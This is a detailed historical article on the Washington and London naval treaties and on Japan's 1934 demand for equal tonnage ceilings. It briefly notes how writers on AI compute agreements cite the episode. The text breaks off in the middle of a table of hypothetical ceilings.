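# Japan's demand for equal naval ceilings and the end of the treaty ratios, 1934–36

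## The naval ratios Japan accepted in 1922 and 1930

From 1922 to the end of 1936, treaties limited the size of the British, American and Japanese navies. The ratio for battleships was 5:5:3, with Japan's share the smallest. In October 1934 Japan asked the other two governments to replace the ratios with a single ceiling on total tonnage, the same for all three navies. They refused. In December 1934 Japan gave formal notice that it was ending the Washington Treaty of 1922, and Time reported that this treaty and the London Treaty of 1930 would both end on 31 December 1936. Japan's delegates left a last conference in London in January 1936, and the limits on fleet size lapsed at the end of that year. People who study limits on AI compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, cite the episode because rival powers capped a measurable stock of hardware and then failed to renew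 the cap. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looks to the treaty for its exit terms, and the R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* cites Japan's departure as a warning against any binding agreement with China.

### What the treaties counted

Capital ships were battleships and battlecruisers, the largest gun-armed warships of the time. The *Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy* (1922), negotiated at Washington and printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, defined the term more precisely. Any future warship other than an aircraft carrier counted as a capital ship if it displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried a gun with a calibre (bore width) of more than 8 inches.

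Tonnages here are in long tons (2,240 pounds) of standard displacement, the weight of a ship complete, crewed and ready for sea, with ammunition, stores and drinking water aboard but without fuel or reserve boiler feed water. Because fuel was excluded, a ship could carry enough oil to cross the Pacific without any of it counting against the limit. Ships already afloat in 1922 kept the tonnage their own navies had assigned them, so the totals for existing fleets are not fully comparable.

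The naval treaties used two kinds of limits. Quantitative limits restrict the number or total tonnage of a navy's ships, while qualitative limits restrict the size or gun calibre of each ship. A navy under only a qualitative limit can build as many ships as it can afford, provided each stays within the limit, as happened with cruisers in the 1920s.

### The Washington Treaty

Three navies came out of the First World War with large building programmes or plans for them. President Warren Harding opened a conference in Washington on 12 November 1921, and his Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, then proposed that all three stop building, naming the ships he wanted abandoned or scrapped. John Maurer, a historian at the US Naval War College, argues in The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* that Hughes could do this because the United States could best afford a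 naval race. Japan would have struggled to pay for one. Its navy wanted eight new battleships and eight new battlecruisers, and the naval budget had risen from about 85 million yen in 1915 to about 484 million in 1921, almost a third of all state spending. The economy shrank by more than 8 percent that year. Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister who had won approval for the programme, said he was at his wit's end over its cost.

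The five powers at the conference, including France and Italy, signed the treaty on 6 February 1922, and it came into force on 17 August 1923. The official British print, *Treaty Between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1924), gives the central figures in Article IV. The United States and the British Empire could each have 525,000 tons of capital ships and Japan 315,000, a ratio of exactly 5:5:3. France and Italy could have 175,000 tons each. The limits for aircraft carriers were 135,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 81,000 for Japan (again 60 percent of the American or British total), and 60,000 each for France and Italy.

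In addition to these totals, the treaty set qualitative limits on individual ships. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 16 inches. A carrier could not exceed 27,000 tons, though each navy could build two of up to 33,000 tons and could use hulls for them that it would otherwise have had to scrap. All other fighting ships were limited to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but the treaty set no total for cruisers, destroyers or submarines.

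The Article IV figures were ceilings on replacement tonnage, meaning the size each battle fleet could reach once new ships had replaced old ones. The signatories settled the existing fleets separately, ship by ship. Britain kept 22 named capital ships, the United States 18 and Japan 10. They had to dispose of all their other capital ships, built or building. Within six months of the treaty's entry into force, the owner had to make each of these ships useless for war by removing or destroying its guns, fire-control instruments, ammunition, torpedoes and radio, along with either its side armour and conning tower or its engines. Within eighteen months, the owner had to sink the ship permanently or break it up, except that each navy could keep one at a time as a target. A second set of tables fixed which of the surviving ships each navy would scrap in later years as replacements arrived. The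 practice of naming individual items has also appealed to people drafting rules for AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would limit AI training, cites the ship tables in a footnote.

Japan's share of the tonnage listed by ship in the treaty was slightly below its nominal ratio. The treaty let the United States finish two more battleships and Britain build two new ones if they removed older ships from their lists in exchange. After those changes, the American list totaled 525,850 tons, the British 558,950 and the Japanese 301,320, which gave Japan 57 percent of the American tonnage and 54 percent of the British.

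The last large element was the building holiday, which barred navies from laying down capital ships until 12 November 1931, ten years after the conference had opened. The only exceptions were the two British ships and some replacements for France and Italy. After the holiday, a navy could replace a ship twenty years after its completion and start building the successor after seventeen. Navies also could not get round the holiday by rebuilding their old ships. They could add up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines to each ship, but Britain, the United States and Japan could not fit bigger guns or, apart from work already begun on one British ship, thicker side armour.

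### Sixty percent and the island bases

Kato, who led Japan's delegation, came to the conference seeking 70 percent. Naval experts in Tokyo had settled on that ratio beforehand, for reasons that also figured in the navy's later revolt against the treaties. The difference in tonnage was small. Seventy percent of 525,000 tons is 367,500, which is 52,500 tons more than Japan got, or one and a half battleships of the largest permitted size.

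*Memorandum of Conversation*, a 1936 State Department paper by Robert Pell, records minutes of the bargaining in December 1921, which Pell took down as a colleague read them out. On 2 December Kato told Hughes and Arthur Balfour, the head of the British delegation, that he believed Japan was entitled to 70 percent. He did not want to argue the technical case, since he expected that to lead nowhere, but he did not know how to justify 60 percent at home. One obstacle was the *Mutsu*, a new battleship on the American scrapping list, which had steamed 500 miles under its own power and had joined the navy two days before. Another was the alarm in Japan at news of American fortifications on Pacific islands. He said it would help him if the United States agreed to add nothing to its fortifications and bases in Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii. Japan would then leave Formosa (now Taiwan), the Pescadores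 and Oshima unfortified. He warned that even then he would find 60 percent hard to accept.

Hughes had first proposed a looser arrangement in which either country could fortify its islands if it gave notice, and the other could then cancel the whole naval agreement and build as it liked. He would consider Kato's freeze only as part of a package in which Japan also accepted the American naval plan and a four-power treaty on the Pacific. The U.S. Naval Institute describes that treaty as a face-saving substitute for the alliance between Britain and Japan, which the two governments gave up to calm American suspicions.

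The result was Article XIX, the non-fortification clause. The three Pacific powers promised to keep fortifications and naval bases in listed territories as they stood on the day of signature. The list covered the United States' Pacific islands, including Guam, the Philippines and the Aleutians, but exempted Hawaii, so Kato did not get everything he had asked for. It also covered Hong Kong and Britain's island possessions east of 110 degrees east, with exceptions for Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Singapore, at about 104 degrees, fell outside it. Japan accepted limits on more territory than Kato had offered, including the Kurile, Bonin and Ryukyu islands, but its home islands were unrestricted and it kept the *Mutsu*.

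The clause's restriction on dockyards mattered most for the balance of power. Besides new fortifications and new bases, the clause ruled out any measure "to increase the existing naval facilities for the repair and maintenance of naval forces". A battle fleet of the 1920s needed fuel, ammunition and dry docks within reach of where it fought. Hawaii is more than 3,000 nautical miles from Tokyo. An American fleet sent to Japanese waters would have arrived with no major base nearby, and a seriously damaged ship would have had to sail all the way back, while the Japanese fleet would have been fighting close to its own yards.

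With both navies at their ceilings, the American battle fleet was 210,000 tons larger than Japan's, a margin equal to 40 percent of the American total. The two sides would be level if two-fifths of the American fleet was in the Atlantic, under repair or already lost on the way across the Pacific. Article XIX made this much more likely. It did not help Japan attack Hawaii or California, so 60 percent could be enough to defend Japan's home waters but far too little to threaten America's.

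Maurer, in The National Interest, goes further, concluding that the trade gave Japan naval dominance in the western Pacific. Remarks by American officers in 1936 partly support him. General Stanley Embick told the meeting that Pell recorded that the army considered the Philippines indefensible and that sending more guns there would serve no purpose. It is less clear how much the United States gave up. Norman Davis, the diplomat who chaired that meeting, said that his country had surrendered its superiority in the Pacific in return for a pledge of political stability. But Hughes had expected that Congress would never pay for large bases in Guam and the Philippines in peacetime, and Admiral William Standley remarked in 1936 that the United States had held the Philippines for 38 years without fortifying them. If Hughes was right, he gave up something that the United States was not going to use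 and that Japan badly wanted. That would explain how Kato could accept the clause as compensation for ten percentage points of battleships. But Asada (1993), in *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty*, traces strong and growing opposition to the limits among Japanese officers during the 1920s, above all in the Naval General Staff, which drew up the navy's war plans.

### How the Washington Treaty could end

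Article XXIII set the rules for ending the treaty, and these shaped what Japan could do in 1934. The earliest the treaty could end was 31 December 1936, which required a government to give notice by 31 December 1934. If none did, the treaty would stay in force until two years after a government gave notice, so notice in June 1935 would have ended it in June 1937. A government gave notice in writing to the United States, which sent certified copies to the other powers. The two years ran from the day Washington received the notice, and all five powers had to meet in conference within a year of that day.

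A government could leave the treaty without giving a reason. Article XXI allowed a power that thought its security had changed to call a conference and ask for amendments, but a power could leave without doing this first.

The most consequential rule in Article XXIII was that notice from any one signatory ended the treaty for all five. A signatory could not withdraw from the ratio alone, because the tonnage totals, the 35,000-ton limit and the freeze on Pacific bases were all in the same treaty and would end together. A Japanese government that wanted to end the 60 percent limit therefore also had to give up the freeze on bases, which Kato had obtained in exchange for accepting that limit.

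Some writers on AI agreements have misstated these terms. The R Street Institute describes a party that leaves and builds freely while its former partners stay constrained, and dates Japan's unrestricted building from 1934. Legally, Japan remained under the limits for two years after its notice, and the Washington Treaty then ended for all five powers at once. Finke describes the two-year notice correctly but places Japan's use of it at the end of a "24-year period", when the treaty was less than thirteen years old.

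### The London Treaty of 1930

For most of the 1920s, the Washington Treaty's 5:5:3 ratio applied only to the total tonnage of capital ships and aircraft carriers, so competition moved to smaller warships. Navies built cruisers up to the permitted 10,000 tons and armed them with 8-inch guns. According to Pen & Sword's description of its book *Warships After London*, the French and the Japanese took particular advantage of the lack of limits on cruiser and submarine totals to make up for their inferiority in capital ships. Britain and the United States wanted to extend the ratio to other classes. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed, but a second one, in London, produced a treaty on 22 April 1930.

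Its full text is in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. The five powers extended the capital ship building holiday through 1936, with an exception for France and Italy. Britain agreed to dispose of five more capital ships, the United States three and Japan one. That left Britain and the United States with 15 each and Japan with 9, an exact 5:5:3 ratio. By the tonnages in the 1922 lists, Japan had almost exactly 60 percent of the American total.

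For smaller warships, the diplomats first had to define the classes. A cruiser was a surface warship, other than a capital ship or carrier, of more than 1,850 tons or with a gun above 5.1 inches. The treaty divided cruisers by gun calibre, and naval writers call those with guns above 6.1 inches heavy cruisers and the rest light cruisers. The names are slightly misleading, because the division did not depend on weight and a light cruiser could be as large as a heavy one. A destroyer was a surface warship of no more than 1,850 tons with guns of no more than 5.1 inches. The treaty limited submarines to 2,000 tons but allowed each navy three larger boats.

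Britain, the United States and Japan then accepted limits on the total tonnage of completed ships they could have in each class on 31 December 1936. France and Italy did not join this part of the treaty. The figures below come from NavWeaps and match those in a New Zealand parliamentary print at the National Library of New Zealand. The totals and percentages are calculated from these figures.

| Class | United States (tons) | British Commonwealth (tons) | Japan (tons) | Japan as % of US | Japan as % of Britain |
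|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60.2 | 73.8 |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70.0 | 52.3 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70.3 | 70.3 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| All four classes | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 69.8 | 67.8 |

Japan had also wanted 70 percent in heavy cruisers, but gave way. The National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference* records the outcome in that class as 10:10:6. This ratio is correct for the United States but not for Britain, which had accepted a lower limit than the United States. Japan's heavy cruiser tonnage was nearly 74 percent of Britain's. The maximum number of ships was 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan.

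Japan's heavy cruiser tonnage could not fall to 60 percent of the American total until 1938, after the 1930 treaty had expired. Under Article 18 the Americans planned to complete fifteen heavy cruisers, or 150,000 tons, by 1935. If they chose to build the last three, they could not complete the sixteenth before 1936, the seventeenth before 1937 or the eighteenth before 1938. Japan's 108,400 tons came to 72 percent of the tonnage of fifteen American ships and about 68 percent of that of sixteen. Japan therefore had close to the 70 percent it had asked for while the treaty was in force, but it had conceded the principle of that ratio and weakened its starting position for any later agreement.

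Submarines were the only class in which the three navies had the same ceiling, 52,700 tons. Britain and the United States accepted this limit four years before Japan proposed a common upper limit for whole fleets, but it was low, a tenth of the tonnage either of them could have in capital ships.

The 5:5:3 ratio therefore never applied to the three navies as a whole. Before 1930 most types of warship had no ratio. After 1930, adding the ceilings for capital ships and carriers to those in the table gives Japan 763,050 tons, about 64 percent of the totals for the United States (1,186,200) and Britain (1,201,700). This calculation treats a ton of submarine as equal to a ton of battleship, which admirals of the time would not have done. The 60 percent figure mattered so much because it applied to the ships that were widely expected to decide a war.

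The London limits were also somewhat flexible. A navy could move tonnage between light cruisers and destroyers, up to 10 percent of the total for the class that received it. Article 21, an escalator clause, applied if new construction by a country outside the three-power limits, such as France or Italy, materially affected the security of one of the three. That government could announce an increase above its limits, with its reasons, and the other two could then increase in proportion.

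The signing of this treaty set off a political crisis in Tokyo. Unlike the Washington Treaty, the treaty was due to lapse on 31 December 1936 whether or not anyone gave notice. Under Article 23, the five powers were to hold another conference in 1935 to draft a replacement, and nothing they had accepted in 1930 would prejudice the position any of them took there.

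## Why Japan's navy decided to end the ratios, 1930–34

According to the National Diet Library, Japan's cabinet resolved in November 1929 to demand 70 percent of American tonnage at the 1930 London conference, both in heavy cruisers and in the smaller classes as a whole. It also resolved to keep Japan's submarines at their existing 78,000 tons. Kato Tomosaburo had tried and failed to get a 70 percent ratio at Washington. Japanese officers told American naval attachés in Tokyo that with less than 70 percent of America's naval strength, Japan would lose any war between the two countries.

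### The 70 percent doctrine

The navy's demand for 70 percent of American naval strength came from its plan for a war with the United States. Sato Tetsutaro, a naval strategist, had argued for that figure before the First World War. By the 1920s the navy expected the American fleet to cross the Pacific towards the Philippines, and it planned to fight that fleet in two stages. Submarines and aircraft would wear it down on its way, and cruisers and destroyers would attack it at night with torpedoes. Japan's battleships would then meet the remainder in one decisive battle close to home. The model was the Battle of Tsushima in 1905, when the Japanese destroyed a Russian fleet at the end of its voyage from the Baltic.

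The Japanese were right about American plans. Andrade's *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937* describes War Plan Orange, the American plan for a war with Japan. Its planners thought the Philippines would be extremely hard to defend and allowed for losing them. If that happened, the fleet's main task would be to retake them.

Japanese officers reckoned that an attacking fleet needed to be about 50 percent stronger than the defender. Ten American ships would be 43 percent stronger than seven Japanese ships, just short of that margin, but 67 percent stronger than six. By this rule of thumb, the disputed difference between a 60 and a 70 percent ratio decided whether the United States could attack Japan with confidence.

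A formula that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War shows why modest differences in numbers can matter so much. Suppose that all ships are equally good and that every ship can fire at any enemy ship. Each fleet then loses ships at a rate proportional to the number of enemy ships still firing. If A and J are the numbers of American and Japanese ships, and k is the rate at which one ship destroys enemy ships, then

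dA/dt = −kJ and dJ/dt = −kA.

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that A² − J² stays constant throughout the battle. Fighting strength therefore grows with the square of the number of ships. A fleet with 60 percent of the enemy's ships has 0.6², or 36 percent, of its fighting strength, and a fleet with 70 percent has 49 percent. Increasing a fleet from six ships to seven, which is a sixth more ships, raises its fighting strength by more than a third.

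Japan would still lose a straight fight at either ratio. If ten American ships met seven Japanese ones and both sides fought to the end, about seven American ships would survive (the square root of 100 − 49). Japan's chances therefore depended on what happened before the main battle. The table applies the square law to an American fleet that starts with ten ships and loses some on the way.

| American losses before the battle | Against six Japanese ships | Against seven Japanese ships |
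|---|---|---|
| None | American win, 8.0 ships left | American win, 7.1 ships left |
| 20 percent | American win, 5.3 ships left | American win, 3.9 ships left |
| 30 percent | American win, 3.6 ships left | Even |
| 40 percent | Even | Japanese win, 3.6 ships left |

On this reasoning, the London Treaty hurt Japan badly in submarines, the one class in which it had equality. The ceiling of 52,700 tons was about a third below what the cabinet had wanted to keep, and the navy was counting on submarines to do much of the early damage.

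Japanese officers had settled on 70 percent before Lanchester published, so they did not get the figure from him. His law is only a rough guide to a real battle. Ships in a long line could not all reach the whole enemy line, and crews, armour, speed and visibility were never equal. The equations have no term for carrier aircraft, which could sink a ship from far beyond gun range, or for an admiral who breaks off the action. They also leave out what happens after the battle. The United States could delay its advance, build more ships and return, so even a Japanese victory might not have ended the war.

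Kato Tomosaburo had concluded from the same American advantage in shipbuilding that Japan gained from any treaty that limited American building, even if it held Japan to 60 percent of American tonnage.

### Who could bind the navy

Officers who agreed with him became known as the Treaty faction. They held many of the senior posts in the Navy Ministry, which ran the navy's administration and budget. Their opponents, the Fleet faction, gathered around Kato Kanji, an admiral who had been at Washington with Kato Tomosaburo but was not related to him. Kato Kanji believed that Japan was entitled to parity and regarded 70 percent as the lowest ratio it could accept.

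By 1930 Kato Kanji was chief of the Naval General Staff. The National Diet Library, which lists him as Kato Hiroharu, records that he seemed at one point to accept the London compromise but then tried to appeal to the Emperor to block it. According to Fanning's *Peace and Disarmament* (1994), the constitution gave the military a right of direct appeal to the throne, which left the prime minister, the cabinet and the Diet (parliament) in a weak position. The navy argued that the Emperor held supreme command of the forces and that the government had infringed this authority by signing the treaty over the objections of his naval chief of staff. If so, no Japanese cabinet could promise foreign governments a limit that the Naval General Staff opposed.

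Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi won this dispute. The General Staff, the opposition Seiyukai party and right-wing civilians all attacked him, but he had the support of public opinion and of Prince Saionji, the last of the elder statesmen who advised the Emperor. Japan ratified the treaty on 2 October 1930. On 14 November a right-wing extremist shot Hamaguchi at Tokyo Station, and he died the following August.

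In September 1931 the Japanese army attacked Chinese forces in Manchuria without the cabinet's approval and then occupied the region. The Washington settlement had included both the naval limits and a treaty in which nine powers promised to respect China's integrity. According to Andrade, Henry Stimson, the American Secretary of State, wrote in February 1932 that the Washington treaties were all connected and that violating one put the others at risk.

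The League of Nations also rejected Japan's case over Manchuria, and in March 1933 Japan announced that it was leaving. Its decision raised awkward questions about the former German islands in the central Pacific, which Japan governed under a League mandate and which lay across the American route to the Philippines. Navy Minister Osumi Mineo called the islands the lifeline of Japan's sea defence, because an enemy holding them could send heavy bombers against parts of Japan.

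The army's success in Manchuria put pressure on the navy too. In December 1934 the American ambassador in Tokyo, Joseph Grew, recalled a warning from his Dutch colleague, General Pabst, that the navy wanted to match the army's deeds to avoid losing standing with the public (Grew 1934, *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*). Pabst even thought the navy capable of seizing Guam, which Grew considered unlikely but did not rule out.

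Meanwhile the Treaty faction was losing its leaders. Grew described this in a letter of 15 September 1933, which prosecutors later read out at the trial of Japan's wartime leaders (International Military Tribunal for the Far East, *Record of Proceedings*, 1946). Admirals Takarabe, Yamanashi and Taniguchi had all retired, and people generally believed the reason was their support for the London Treaty. Takarabe had been navy minister in 1930, Yamanashi his deputy, and Taniguchi Kato Kanji's successor at the General Staff. According to the Japanese press, Taniguchi's departure ended high-level naval support for keeping the treaties as they were. He left during the trials of the men who had killed another prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, on 15 May 1932, and Grew wrote that those trials had stirred great patriotic feeling against the treaty. Osumi, whom the Fleet faction strongly influenced,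 also pushed out Hori Teikichi, another leading supporter of the limits.

### Unused American headroom

The Fleet faction might have found the ratios easier to tolerate if the United States had continued to build less than the treaties allowed. The American battle fleet was at its limit, but most other classes were well below theirs. In May 1930 Congressman Fred Britten introduced a bill to close the gap. The table compares Andrade's figures for the tonnage the US Navy would have had to lay down before 1936 with the treaty limits.

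| Class | Permitted to the United States (tons) | New tonnage in the Britten bill (tons) | New tonnage as % of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 | 69,000 | 51 |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 73,500 | 51 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 55,500 | 37 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 42,100 | 80 |
| Total | 481,200 | 240,100 | 50 |

The American navy therefore had to build half of its allowance in these four classes to reach the limits on time. Not all of this was unused allowance in 1930, since many of the new destroyers and submarines would have replaced ships that were growing too old. The cost was more than $500 million, and Congress took no action.

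President Herbert Hoover saw the London Treaty as a step towards further disarmament and, in Andrade's account, allowed the US Navy little more than token replacement of old ships. On 12 September 1931, six days before the Japanese army attacked in Manchuria, the chairman of the House Appropriations Committee, Will Wood, told reporters after a talk with Hoover that the navy did not need to reach treaty strength. "No wars are on now and no wars are in sight", he said.

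In his 1933 letter, Grew wrote that Japan's naval leaders had expected to arrive at the 1935 conference with their own fleet built to the limit and the American fleet "hardly 75% effective". If that means 75 percent of the permitted tonnage, which may be reading Grew too literally, Japan would have had about 86 percent of the actual American total instead of the 64 percent the treaties allowed. Vice Admiral Takahashi, the deputy chief of the Naval General Staff, told an American attaché that Japan would demand parity in 1935 and that its delegates would go home if they did not get it.

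Then the United States began to build. The Japanese press reported that the new Roosevelt administration's 1933 programme would bring the American fleet up to its treaty limits, but Grew understood that the fleet would still be about 175,000 tons short. By Grew's figure, a Japanese fleet at its own limits would have had about 75 percent of the American tonnage, still more than the doctrine required. But in March 1934 Congress passed the Vinson-Trammell Act, which authorised the navy to build up to the limits. If Congress also paid for the ships, Japan would fall to 64 percent of the American tonnage overall and 60 percent in battleships and carriers.

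It was uncertain whether Congress would pay. Andrade notes that Congress had authorised twelve destroyers in 1916 but provided no money to start any of them until the early 1930s.

The Vinson-Trammell Act cannot have been the origin of Japan's demand for parity, because Takahashi had stated the demand at least six months earlier. The Manawatu Standard's *Rumours Denied* (September 1933) reported that Japan was setting up a naval commission to prepare the case, and gave the 1933 American programme as the reason. Japan's own building was not simply a response to that programme, however. Grew pointed out that the Japanese navy had announced its second replenishment programme, in almost its final form, in January 1933, several months before the American one.

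As long as the United States built less than the treaties allowed, Japan could stay in them and have something close to equality at sea. American building took away that option. Grew thought the navy then had to either end the treaties and enter a hopeless competition with much richer countries, or accept the ratios and face a public it had taught to despise them.

### The decision of September 1934

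On 27 January 1934 Osumi told the Diet that Japan intended to serve notice within the year that it wanted the ratios changed, according to the Ashburton Guardian's *Parity Demanded* (1934), which added that Japan considered parity necessary for its defence. Four days later Foreign Minister Hirota Koki told the Diet that the government had not yet decided its policy, but he also said, as Grew reported, that he doubted whether it was rational to limit navies by ratio at all.

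The two ministries still disagreed in June about how to end the Washington Treaty. The State Department's *List of Papers* summarises a despatch from Grew on the 14th about their differences. At the end of May the foreign minister, Hirota, was waiting for the admirals to tell him what he could negotiate. He told Grew that the first talks in London would have to be limited in scope because the navy was not ready to discuss technical questions.

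In July Admiral Okada Keisuke became prime minister. Yoshida Shigeru, a former vice foreign minister, told Grew that Saionji had picked Okada because he wanted the naval conference to succeed. Okada had helped to get the London Treaty through the crisis of 1930. His appointment did not soften the navy's position. The Southland Times' *Naval Policy* (1934) reprinted a report by the Daily Herald's diplomatic correspondent, who predicted within days of the appointment that Japan would insist on complete parity and would denounce both treaties if it was refused.

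For a time the Foreign Ministry held out some hope that Japan might not have to give notice to end the Washington Treaty. On 29 August its spokesman said that Japan would bring an entirely new scheme to London. The Auckland Star (1934) reported that formal notice would be unnecessary if the other powers agreed to the scheme, but that Japan would have to end the treaty if they refused. The cabinet settled the policy around the start of September. According to The World War II Multimedia Database, the American naval attaché, Fred Rogers, reported on the 7th that under this policy Japan would demand equality with Britain and the United States, and would denounce the treaty before the end of the year to clear the way for a new one.

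On 11 September Yoshida brought Grew a message from Hirota, who was not free to deliver it himself until the navy had drawn up its plans. The message was that Japan's position would not necessarily be as rigid as the newspapers suggested. Yoshida believed that Hirota and Okada held much the same views and that even Osumi was not far from them, though Osumi had to placate a strong group of uncompromising admirals. Yoshida added that minorities had sometimes beaten majorities.

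He followed the visit with a letter, which the embassy took as a hint that the budget might be the deciding factor in Japanese policy. If so, the Americans could expect Japan to settle once it had worked out what a naval race would cost. On 17 September, however, Hirota told Grew that Japan had definitely decided to give notice before 31 December.

A month before the three-power talks began, Japan decided to end the Washington Treaty. It could have given notice later, but the limits would then have ended later too.

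Hirota continued to reassure the Americans, telling their chargé d'affaires, Neville, on 25 September that Japan had "no intention whatever" of building a navy equal to theirs or Britain's. Neville reported in *The Chargé in Japan (Neville) to the Secretary of State* that Hirota hoped no power would increase the total tonnage it had on 1 January 1937. Such a freeze would have kept Japan's navy smaller than the other two. This is hard to reconcile with the navy's demand for the right to build up to the same ceiling, and it suggests that the foreign and navy ministries still disagreed about what should replace the ratios, despite the cabinet's decision.

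### Security, status, money and faction

The 70 percent doctrine explains why officers had resented the ratios since 1921, but not why they asked for parity. On the navy's own theory, 70 percent in every class was enough to defend Japan, and ending the treaties could worsen the balance by freeing the United States to build without limit. Public statements about the danger were also inconsistent. Grew noticed that the Japanese press claimed the country could not defend its shores with less than parity while boasting that its navy was already stronger than the American one.

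Leaving the treaties looked less risky to anyone who expected the United States not to build. Grew concluded in December 1934 that Japan had based its whole naval policy on that assumption, which Hoover's record and the Depression had encouraged. A plan for guiding public opinion, dated 12 October 1934, also played down the risk. It comes from the Navy Ministry's archives, and prosecutors submitted it to the International Military Tribunal for the Far East. Officials were to say that a failure in London need not lead to a building race, considering conditions in the various countries, and that if one did begin, the authorities were confident they could defend Japan by independent measures. Because the plan was a script for propaganda, it is imperfect evidence of what the admirals believed. But it suggests that they did not expect leaving the treaties to harm Japan much, or at least did not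 want the public to worry about it.

Cost was a strong argument for keeping the limits. Grew put the 1935–36 budget at about 2.19 billion yen, with 47 percent, or roughly a billion yen, for the army and navy. The estimated national debt for 1936 was 9.88 billion yen, close to the national income for 1930. Osumi himself had admitted to a United Press correspondent that the treaties had checked competition in capital ships and lightened the burden on taxpayers. But the navy's interest differed from the taxpayers', because it was competing with the army for money and a growing American fleet helped it ask for more. Grew complained in 1933 that "anything" now served as an excuse for increased armaments.

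National pride mattered by 1934, but the navy had done much to create it. In 1930 public opinion had helped Hamaguchi to defeat the General Staff. Three years later Grew described a universal demand for better ratios, which he attributed to a campaign by military leaders. In the October plan the navy was still trying to influence the public, citing Japan's departure from the League as proof that an international conference might not recognise a just claim.

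This campaign made retreat harder. TIME's *International Words of Warning* reports that when Norman Davis defended the existing treaties in a speech, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Amau Eiji replied that no Japanese government could last a day if it compromised on the decision to end the Washington Treaty. Amau had a bargaining reason to say so, but two prime ministers had died after attacks by extremists since 1930. Grew agreed that Japan had made it very hard to back down, but he thought its leaders were skilled enough at propaganda to reverse public opinion. He expected them to seek a compromise once the United States had built its ships, but they did not.

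Factional interest best explains the timing of the decision. The doctrine was decades old and the budget was under more strain in 1934 than in 1930, yet the government, which had overruled the General Staff in 1930, was carrying out its wishes by 1934. Between those years, the navy had lost its most senior defenders of the treaties, and politicians had seen what could happen to a prime minister who opposed the Fleet faction's supporters. Trotter (2008), in *Tentative Steps for an Anglo-Japanese Rapprochement in 1934*, judges that the Japanese government was in no position to renew the treaties and that the politics mattered at least as much as the technical questions. American building made the issue more pressing, but the General Staff had planned to ask for parity even when it expected the American fleet to remain weak.

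Much of the evidence for a moderate majority in Tokyo comes from Yoshida and Hirota, who both wanted the Americans to believe there was one. Some senior figures certainly were moderates. In November 1934 Admiral Saito Makoto, a former navy minister who had been prime minister until that July, wrote in the Christian Science Monitor, a Boston newspaper, that the London talks must succeed for the sake of world peace. *Jingoists of Japan* describes the article, which also blamed deliberate propaganda for endangering the talks.

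## What Japan proposed in October 1934

On 22 November 1934 Japan's embassy in Washington partly disowned Admiral Saito's article. According to *Naval Arms*, a report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, the embassy confirmed that he had given an interview in August. But it said he had never seen or approved the article and denied that he had described any division of opinion in Japan on naval matters. The Boston newspaper then printed a letter approving the article, supposedly signed by Saito. By this time Japan's delegates had spent a month in London arguing for a treaty without ratios.

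### The plan and its gaps

Matsudaira Tsuneo, the Japanese ambassador in London, and Rear Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, who spoke for the navy, opened talks with the British on 23 October and met the Americans the next day. Davis reported in *The Chairman of the American Delegation to the Preliminary Naval Conversations* that Sir John Simon, the British Foreign Secretary, did not yet know how much of the Washington and London treaties Japan wanted to change and meant to hear the delegates out before deciding how to respond. The Japanese delegates proposed a new treaty to replace both, according to the Manawatu Standard's *Naval Treaties* (1934).

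A British official summary of 29 October, printed in Papers Past's *Naval Talks in London*, divides Japan's plan into two parts. The quantitative part was a common upper limit on total tonnage, with considerable freedom in how each navy used it. The 1930 treaty had set a separate limit for each class of smaller warship. Under a single total, a navy could give up one 35,000-ton battleship and build seventeen 2,000-ton submarines instead. The qualitative part was a drastic limit on "offensive" ships. The two parts conflicted, because the more types a new treaty banned or cut, the less freedom a navy would have in using its tonnage.

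The Japanese made these proposals orally, and the Dominion's *London Naval Talks* (1934) reported that no single document contained them. Most of the written versions come from later statements by Japanese officials, which differ in their details.

The largest gap was the height of the ceiling. The Americans suggested that a small committee of experts work on the plan. According to the News Chronicle, a London newspaper, the Japanese refused to discuss details until the other governments accepted the principle of equality, and the Americans wanted a precise definition of equality before they would discuss it. Japan was less strict with the British, and on 26 October naval experts from the two countries met at the Admiralty to go over technical points.

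It was also unclear which navies the ceiling would cover. Papers Past's *No Ratios* reports that Saito Hiroshi, the Japanese ambassador in Washington, proposed a limit for "all navies" in a speech in Philadelphia in November. The following March, Navy Minister Osumi spoke only of Japan, Britain and the United States in answers to the Welsh journalist Gareth Jones, which appear in *What Japan Wants in Naval Treaty* (Jones, 1935). That would have left the position of France and Italy, both parties to the Washington Treaty, undefined. In the same answers, Osumi described a limit on "fighting power" rather than tonnage. If he meant this literally, the three governments would have needed a way to compare a ton of submarine with a ton of battleship.

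According to the Otago Daily Times' *Naval Problems* (1934), the delegates also reportedly had instructions to keep fortresses, naval bases and Far Eastern politics out of the talks. The freeze on American bases in the western Pacific would end with the Washington Treaty, so the balance under any new ceiling would depend partly on what the United States then built in Guam and the Philippines.

### What different ceilings would have required

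Depending on the ceiling, equality could have meant a large building programme for Japan or large-scale scrapping for everyone else. The table illustrates this for capital ships only, starting from the Washington Treaty's totals of 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States and 315,000 for Japan. The ship numbers assume 35,000 tons per ship.

| Common ceiling (tons) | Japan | Britain and the United States, each |
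|---|---|---|
| 525,000 | May add 210,000 tons (6 ships) | No change |
| 420,000 | May add 105,000 tons (3 ships) | Scrap 105,000 tons (3 ships) |
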